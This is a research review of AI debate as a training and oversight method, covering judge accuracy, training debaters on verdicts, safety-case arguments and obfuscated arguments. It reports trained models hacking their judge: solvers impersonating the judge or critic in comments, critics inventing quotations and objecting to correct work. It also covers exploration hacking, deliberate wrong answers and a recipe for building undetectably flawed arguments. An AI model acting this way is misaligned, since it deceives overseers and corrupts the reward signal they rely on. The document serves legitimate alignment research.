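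Discussion has a large advantage over debate, but the judge contributed little to it. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the experts in effect decided the answers. When the experts were GPT-4o and Claude, a judge who always believed Claude would have scored eight points higher than one who read the discussions. Only the other pair of experts did better together than its stronger member did alone.

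Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both experts settle on the wrong answer, and their figures show how easily this can happen. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer in 86% of the turns in which it held the right one, and to the right answer in 87% of those in which it held the wrong one. Because it switched about equally often in both cases, the outcome depended mainly on Claude. Kimi K2 was more discerning, switching in 27% of the turns in which it was right and 48% of those in which it was wrong.

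The method assumes that the experts are honest. Jiang and colleagues think debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest experts, but their results give a reason to doubt this. In a debate, an honest model has to keep objecting to a lie, so the judge at least sees the objection. In disagreement resolution, a model that gives in as readily as GPT-4o did would soon adopt the lie, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly accept it.

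## Training models on the verdicts

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers instructed models to debate but did not train them on the verdicts. The 2018 proposal was to use the verdicts for training. Two copies of a model debate a question, and the developer adjusts the model to argue more like the winner. After many such debates, the model can answer questions without an opponent or a judge, so users don't have to pay for a debate or read one.

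A study of untrained debaters measures success by how often the judge picks the right side. Training uses the verdicts to improve the model's answers, so they have to reward right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge who makes many mistakes can still do this, but the model might learn to cause those mistakes.

Irving and colleagues chose self-play, in which a model competes against itself, partly because the difficulty adjusts automatically. Early on, a debater needs only a slightly better argument to beat a weak opponent, and its opponent has to improve as it does. The researchers also worried that training might cycle. Both debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

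Since people cannot judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts. This model could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The training experiments described here all use a model as the judge.

### One training step

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. One step of training works as follows:

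1. The program takes a problem and chooses at random whether to train Alice's turn or Bob's.
2. If it chooses Bob's, the model writes one solution as Alice and then several different critiques of that solution as Bob.
3. The judge reads the problem and the solution with each critique in turn, and votes eight times on each version.
4. Bob's reward for a critique is the share of votes that went against Alice, minus a penalty if the critique is too long.
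5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the more successful critiques more likely and the less successful ones less likely.

If the program chooses Alice's turn, the model writes several solutions, each followed by one critique, and the algorithm adjusts how the model writes solutions. The table shows an invented example with four critiques of one solution, where Bob's average reward is 0.375.

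| Critique | Votes for Alice | Bob's reward | Compared with the average | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.250 | −0.125 | less likely |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.250 | less likely |
| 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.375 | more likely |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 | about the same |

Google DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but many similar algorithms compare rewards with a group average in this way. All four critiques are about the same solution, so any difference in reward must come from the critiques or from chance in the judge's votes. Training makes critique 3 more likely even if Alice's answer was right and the critique was nonsense.

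Alice and Bob share one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An update that makes Bob more persuasive therefore also changes the model that writes Alice's solutions. The judge stays the same throughout, and the reward is calculated without the correct answers.

### The first trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt had produced no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues used the hidden-text setting, with a small model, Llama 3 8B, as both debaters and a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They generated two versions of a statement, played out the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's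 side.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). A consultant trained to persuade the same judge became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

Rebuttals contributed little to the result. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after a single consultancy. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers and had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn per debater, which allowed no replies, worked as well as debates with two.

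The opponent may have mattered more during training. By the end, debaters were quoting almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants were quoting fewer and repeating themselves more. The researchers then showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they were trained with.

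These debaters still had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong. Training them this way can improve their arguments but cannot teach them which answer to give. Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her answer, so they could measure whether her answers improved.

### Training against a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues began with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems held out of training. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

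In the comparison runs, Alice had no opponent. Her accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this, and by 60% almost all did. She also wrote with more authority, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

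The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong solutions. Suppose Alice writes 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If Alice then learns to get the judge to accept 69 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.14. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.97, although her solutions are no better.

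The same thing happens with much smaller models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two models on school mathematics problems against several judges, with no critic. The table shows the results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) under three judges from the same family.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepts, before → after | Answers that are right, before → after |
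|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The accepted mistakes could be very simple. The judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution in which the larger of the two models got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers rather than accepted ones, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's errors had held it back. The smaller model did not measurably improve even when rewarded for correct answers.

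Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own accuracy may matter more than its lead over the model. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was less accurate, and the model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. But Wang had only 12 pairings, too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the results provide little evidence about weaker judges, the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues.

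### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then trained the model with Bob as Alice's critic, with a word limit on his critiques that ranged from 50 to 150 across runs. They also trained it on the correct answers, to estimate how much it could improve with a perfect reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
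| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. The lower end of the 95% interval for training with a critic is 73.7%. If that were the true figure, and the figures for training without a critic and with correct answers were exact, the critic would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The study had four runs with a critic, three without one and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

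After the peak, accuracy declined in training without a critic. With a critic, it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Accuracy at the end of training matters more than peak accuracy because a developer without the correct answers could not tell when to stop.

A steady win rate cannot show that training has settled, because both debaters might be improving at the same speed. The researchers therefore matched Alice and Bob each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40% of the way through. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

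It is not clear why the critic helped. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model keeps learning mathematics instead of persuasion as long as the judge remains accurate. In an experiment with a fifth of the training problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them, which shows why training so easily leads to persuasion. The difference may arise because a trick such as impersonating the judge works on any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some.

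Other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside her was no better than having none, or worse. A developer who wants this benefit apparently has to train the critic too, which makes training slower and more complicated. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch was used to train Alice to write solutions.

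They also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. With training she stopped answering wrongly on purpose, whether or not there was a critic, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely instructed to.

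### How the critic learned to win

Bob also found ways to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the study that in early runs without a word limit, Bob won by sheer length and accuracy collapsed. They think debate training probably leads current models to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

Even with a limit, Bob did not always argue honestly. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice really had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it involved real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, he became more aggressive and put text in bold. The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Against this judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

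Bob's instructions eventually made no difference. In most runs, they called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end. Another version asked for the strongest case against Alice and led to the same behaviour. This happened because the reward favoured objecting, even to correct solutions. If Bob confirms a correct solution, the judge may give Alice all eight votes, leaving him with 0. If he raises a quibble that changes two votes, he gets 0.25.

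The researchers accept some of this. Because developers keep only Alice's first answer, the researchers compare Bob to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. If Alice's solution has to survive unfair attacks, she has a reason to make it very clear. One result supports this view. When the researchers instructed both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with that judge.

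But a debater that wins by being forceful is not much help in finding real flaws. A further experiment suggests that Bob could judge Alice's solutions better than he could persuade the judge. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when they rewarded him for his own verdicts, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

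### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, comparing debate with training against a judge alone and training on correct answers. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the model's accuracy increased, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. In Kenton and colleagues' own study, debate reduced judge hacking.

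A model can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to call every solution wrong, and the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 86% to 35%. But a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so each update still favours right answers, though with a weaker signal. An unopposed model does more damage to training, because it can get wrong solutions accepted, and these can then earn almost as much reward as right ones.

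The studies also used different models and problems. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an established set of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues argue that this set was too easy, because the model could solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the increase in accuracy could have come from learning to reason within that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, so their model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

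This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two teams, and the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In both, critics learned to exploit judges. Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, call preventing this an open challenge.

### What a claim of honesty would require

Even if a developer solved that problem and every verdict was a good reward, that would not show that the trained model was honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back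 a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

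The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. If Bob never uses a particular kind of objection, he never earns a reward for it, however good the judge is. Developers would need evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards this way, but Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get robust evidence of that. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she probably had no serious weakness that Bob had been avoiding.

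For the second claim, they compare debate with an ideal procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. That procedure would take far too much work to run, but a debate between excellent players should reach the same result by following a single path through the arguments. This approach works only if the ideal procedure leads to the truth. Random mistakes by the human judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not. The result must also withstand small changes in the probabilities along the way.

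Debaters must also be unable to win with obfuscated arguments, which have flaws that neither side can find. For this, Buhl and colleagues rely on new debate rules, later published in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

A model might behave well during training and differently afterwards, so to support the third claim they would keep training it while it is in use, with every answer and action subject to debate. This gives up one attraction of the 2018 proposal, that the debates could end when training did.

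The fourth claim depends on the setting. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one session and an average of ten (0.5%) are bad. The agent is very unlikely to sabotage a paper undetected if that takes 50 bad actions, but the argument fails if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that these errors are coordinated moves by a hostile agent. They describe their whole argument as "not that strong with current techniques".

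### Where the experiments bear on these claims

The training experiments are relevant to the first two claims. Kenton and colleagues ran matches between earlier and later versions of their debaters, which resembles the test of training Bob further. The results suggest that both debaters had stopped improving. But a debater can stop improving because it never tries a better strategy, and these matches could not show whether that had happened. In small training runs, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that models instructed to underperform took longer to stop doing so when the debates were longer.

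The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The critic kept the judge's verdicts informative, as the argument requires, but even at its best the model got a quarter of the held-out problems wrong. Many of these errors were probably due to lack of ability, since training on correct answers still left 23% wrong, but they count too under Buhl and colleagues' definition. In addition, the judge was a model checking mathematics, so the experiments did not test the biases that human judges share.

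The two groups also disagree about whether Bob should be honest. Buhl and colleagues want a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, while Kenton and colleagues accept Bob lying if Alice's first answer is right. Because one model plays both roles, it has practised bluffing as well as solving problems. The experiment did not measure whether that affects its honesty elsewhere, and the researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

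These experiments provide no support for the third or fourth claim. Kenton and colleagues tested the model on new problems, but these came from a random split of the same collection as the training problems. The results therefore show how the model handles more problems of the same kind, whereas a research agent would constantly meet new kinds.

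## How many turns are worth running

In theory, each added exchange lets a limited judge settle harder questions. In most experiments, though, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first criticism. The exceptions are some experiments in which the critic attacked every answer, right or wrong, and a weak judge did better after also reading a rebuttal.

### Adding rounds and removing rebuttals

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions about stories hidden from the judge. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy changed little in longer debates, but GPT-3.5's fell significantly after the second round. The researchers still chose three rounds for their main experiments so that debaters could criticise their opponents in round 2 and answer criticism in round 3.

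Extra rounds did help in consultancy, perhaps because the judge grew less trusting as it asked more questions. Debate's lead over consultancy may therefore depend partly on how many rounds the researcher runs.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

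Elasky and colleagues compared full proposer-critic debates with debates that ended after the critic's opening. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict at both lengths 94% to 99% of the time. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 was 0.846 without the later speeches and 0.833 with them. In the other two pairs, debate did not help at either length.

The gains from group discussions among models also level off early. In a pilot by Xu and colleagues on 50 science questions, most of the improvement came by the fourth round. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that two models exchanging feedback did best after a single round, with 79.7% correct. In longer exchanges, one model sometimes stopped making progress.

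### When a rebuttal helped

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested rebuttals in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated many answers instead of training models, and measured whether the answers that won debates were right. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The 28 questions came from programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

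When the judge read only the solutions to the programming problems, selecting the ones it preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and made the judge more willing to accept a proof. Some rebuttals must therefore have led the judge to accept bad proofs it would otherwise have rejected.

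The extra text alone does not explain the gains. In another test, the model could use as many tokens as the longest debate to think before writing a solution. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit in their 2026 training experiments, but only with the weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to keep its replies short. This judge's verdicts stayed most informative when training included a solution, critique and rebuttal, less so with a solution and critique, and least with a solution alone. The accuracy of the model's answers followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a model nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal gave no further benefit.

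These results may differ from the earlier ones because the critics had different freedom to agree. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a solution, and they rarely invented flaws in good ones, so there was often nothing to rebut. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned in training to object to almost everything. A right answer needs a defence against such critics. In debates between two assigned answers, each side makes its case in the first round, so both are heard even if the later rounds are cut. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the critic's freedom to agree.

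### Why later turns add so little

The simplest explanation is that a judge can often check a single criticism unaided. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, a judge that had read only the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic itself. Rebuttals could add little because the judge was already using nearly everything the critic knew. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge also fits this explanation, since it could check little for itself.

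One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how much can depend on one claim that a judge can check. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. One critic tested the formula on a network with one central point connected to two outer points. The formula gave 6, and so did the critic's own calculation. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic calculated 4 for the same network, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

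The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one outer point and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The second critic was right that the program fails but wrongly gave the answer as 4. A rebuttal could have truthfully attacked that error and made the faulty program look sound, unless the judge did the calculation itself.

Some judges fail to check even one criticism, and adding turns has not solved this problem. Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 16% of its correct verdicts after the critic's opening and in 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 25% to 53%. The longer debates seem to have prompted more checking, but neither judge did measurably better after a debate than after a consultancy.

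The tasks may also be too shallow to need more turns. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and one quotation can settle a question about a story. Other questions need many exchanges however good the debaters are. Irving and colleagues point out that a dispute about the average of a large dataset has to narrow to smaller and smaller parts, as in the prime-counting game. With a million records, that takes about 20 halvings. None of the experiments that varied debate length used a question like this, so they provide little evidence about long debates, where the benefit should in theory be largest.

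Untrained debaters waste turns. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of presenting new evidence. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent.

But there is little evidence so far that training fixes this. Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters did as well with one turn each as with two. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, Alice learned to fill her rebuttals with bold text, capitals and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics with the rebuttal than without it, which the researchers regard as tentatively encouraging. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals, instead of using ordinary ones, barely changed accuracy. Selection is a weaker test than training, though, and the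 debaters could not reason privately to work out a good reply.

### Do long transcripts confuse the judge?

GPT-3.5's decline after two rounds suggests that some judges lose track of a long debate. Jiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the weakest judges gained most when experts tried to settle their disagreement instead of debating. They think stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict that weaker judges cannot follow.

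Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from an extra turn, but it was a fairly capable model with little room to reason, so the debaters' reasoning could replace some of its own. GPT-3.5 was less capable overall. An extra turn probably helps most when the judge can follow an argument but could not have produced it.

Longer debates can also give a judge more chances to make its own mistakes. Elasky and colleagues examined cases in which both debaters thought a program was right and the judge agreed after the openings, but rejected it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often through an arithmetic error, and overrule both debaters. Its instructions were to verify everything and distrust the proposer. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 was 0.847 at both lengths.

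It is less clear whether later rounds help the side with the right answer. Khan and colleagues infer from the flat or falling accuracy that the side with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds. Yet the model that selected their debaters' drafts rated the wrong side's arguments as less convincing in later rounds and the right side's as more convincing. That model compared each draft with a placeholder instead of the opponent's real statement, which may explain the difference.

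Three rounds did not seem to tire human judges. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. Still, inattention contributed to 25% of wrong verdicts in that study's debates, and confusing debates contributed to 9%. Carro and colleagues kept turns short to hold people's attention. No experiment has measured how human accuracy changes as the same debate gets longer.

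### Asking the judge after every turn

A developer can vary the number of turns by question, using a check from Irving and colleagues. The developer asks for the judge's opinion during each debate to see whether it has settled or is still changing at the end.

The table gives invented probabilities for two sequential debates of six turns. Each figure is the judge's estimate of the chance that Alice is right.

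| Latest statement | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| Alice, round 1 | 72% | 75% |
| Bob, round 1 | 41% | 30% |
| Alice, round 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Bob, round 2 | 58% | 28% |
| Alice, round 3 | 62% | 80% |
| Bob, round 3 | 61% | 25% |

In debate 1, the last statement moved the judge by one percentage point, so another turn would probably change little. In debate 2, the last statement moved the judge by 55 points, to a 75% chance for Bob. The judge was more confident than at the end of debate 1, but would probably have favoured Alice if she had spoken once more.

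The judge has to answer after every statement, not just after every round. With answers only at the end of each round, debate 2 (30%, 28%, 25%) would look more settled than debate 1 (41%, 58%, 61%). Bob always speaks last in a round, so those answers miss the swings between statements.

People may become attached to an opinion once they have stated it, which would make a debate look settled too early. With a model judge, a developer can avoid this by showing each shortened transcript to a fresh copy of the model. The copies' answers will vary by chance, so several verdicts on each transcript give a better measure than one.

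The check shows only that the debaters have stopped changing the judge's opinion, which can still be wrong, for instance if the honest debater has missed the decisive evidence. Elasky and colleagues' comparison comes closest to applying the check, and the 94% to 99% agreement suggests that most of their debates had settled after the first criticism. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their opinions only before and after the debate, so their results cannot show when opinions changed.

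If a debate is still unsettled at its turn limit, the developer can extend the debate or record no decision. Debaters can also argue about whether the limit is long enough. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to resolve, and she and Bob then play it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she was justified in saying that the question is too hard for a debate of that length.

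### What each extra turn costs

A debater has to read the whole transcript before each turn. If every statement has *w* words and a sequential debate has *T* turns, the debaters together reread

*w* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1)) = *w* × *T*(*T* − 1) / 2

words. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table uses statements of 150 words.

| Turns | Words written | Words the debaters reread | Words judges read if asked after every turn |
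|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 6 | 900 | 2,250 | 3,150 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 9,900 | 11,700 |

Going from six turns to twelve doubles how much the debaters write and more than quadruples how much they reread. A judge who decides only at the end reads each word once. The last column assumes that a fresh copy of the judge reads the transcript from the beginning after each turn, so the settling check requires more reading than the debaters do.

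In the hidden-text setting, the source can add more to the debaters' reading than the transcript does. If they reread a 5,000-word story before every turn, they read 30,000 words of story in six turns and 60,000 in twelve. The total number of words they read then grows almost in proportion to the number of turns, until the debate is so much longer that the transcript makes up a large share of the reading.

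Trying several versions of each statement is far more expensive. Arcadia Alignment's three-turn method needed about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 per question. At the same price per call, adding a fourth turn with 20 versions would raise the cost to about $10,000.

The amount a judge must read need not grow as fast as the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer a question, the judge in a suitably designed debate needs to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the transcript. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The result assumes ideal debaters and does not reduce the work they must do. People may also find it hard to judge a fragment of a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100, and warn that this judge might make more mistakes even though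 the method still works in theory.

Separate critiques may be a better use of extra computation than a longer exchange. In a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, one of the researchers reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques or rebuttals had a large effect. A solution and five separate critiques contain as many statements as a six-turn debate, but each critic reads only the solution. At 150 words per statement, the critics read 750 words in total, while the debaters would read 2,250. Because the critics cannot answer one another, this approach works for errors that a single statement can expose, not for disputes that debaters must narrow down step by step.

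## Arguments too long to check

A debate of a few turns can examine only a few steps of an argument. A debater defending a false answer can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that nobody can find the false step, even if both debaters know it exists. Researchers at OpenAI found this problem in debates between people, and much of the later theory of debate is meant to get around it.

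### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes their team's tests of debate with people in all the roles. In 2019 and 2020, the debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

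The early free-text debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Debaters with the wrong answer ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then filled in the parts with true statements, which left the honest debater nothing obvious to attack.

The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater stated a set of claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed claim then became the only subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. These rules stopped debaters from changing the subject, but debaters could still mislead by combining true claims. The team therefore let debaters also dispute, in every round, which answer the claims supported.

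Probabilities caused a different problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so. A dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to score the stated probabilities instead of just naming a winner, so that the penalty for the rare miss outweighs all the small gains.

### Questioning an earlier copy

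Under the stricter rules, debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three of them lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first figure, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She has counted 5 twice, but she can defend either figure by choosing what "between" means after Bob picks one to dispute.

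Bob could easily explain this in such a small case. In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase might be "the displacement due to the iceberg", which could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. The honest debater had very little space to explain the difference to a judge who was new to the subject.

The team's solution, cross-examination, changes the turn rules so that each debater can question earlier copies of its opponent. The orchestrator saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement, and the copy gets the transcript only up to that statement.

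Bob can now ask the copy of Alice that gave the two figures whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, without revealing which figure he plans to dispute. If the answer is no, the second figure is false. If the answer is that both ranges include 5, the figures no longer add up to the number of primes. If Bob asks several copies and their answers conflict, he can quote the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

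Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters needed other methods. One was to go back to the earlier turn and replay the debate from there. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that turn.

In theory, cross-examination also extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long, if the debaters have unlimited ability. But it only stops debaters from changing their answers, and a debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't need to change them. When Bob asks about any step, every copy of Alice can truthfully say that the step is very probably correct.

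### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Bob has time to examine ten. If he has no idea where the flaw is, he has a 1% chance of finding it.

The judge learns almost nothing from the other 99%. If half of all such arguments are sound, and ten checks find no flaw, the chance that this one is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. Bob can say that the conclusion is wrong and that the argument must contain a flaw, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

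Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such an argument for a false claim, F:

1. Alice picks a statement, A, that has about an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle.
2. She claims that A is true, and that if A is true, then F is true.
3. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it is the second. If A is false, it is the first.
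4. She defends each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements that neither debater can settle.

Each repetition doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one of them false. After ten repetitions there are 1,024 steps, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. "If" here has its formal-logic meaning, but Barnes and Christiano report that they could build similar arguments in ordinary language for every physics question they studied.

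Barnes came across such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. She had used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue for the wrong answer. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken.

Factoring large numbers gives a cleaner example. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, so it must be the product of smaller numbers. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could find the factors, but no practical method for that is known. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument is visibly easier to check than the dishonest one. In their physics debates, honest and dishonest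 arguments were much harder to tell apart. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of individual steps to reach the right verdict.

Honest debaters may also recognise that an argument is obfuscated without being able to prove that it is. An expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems can find an approach suspicious because of experience that the judge does not share.

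Ten checks are much more useful if an argument can fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

| False steps needed to overturn a 1,000-step argument | Chance that ten random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 250 | 94% |

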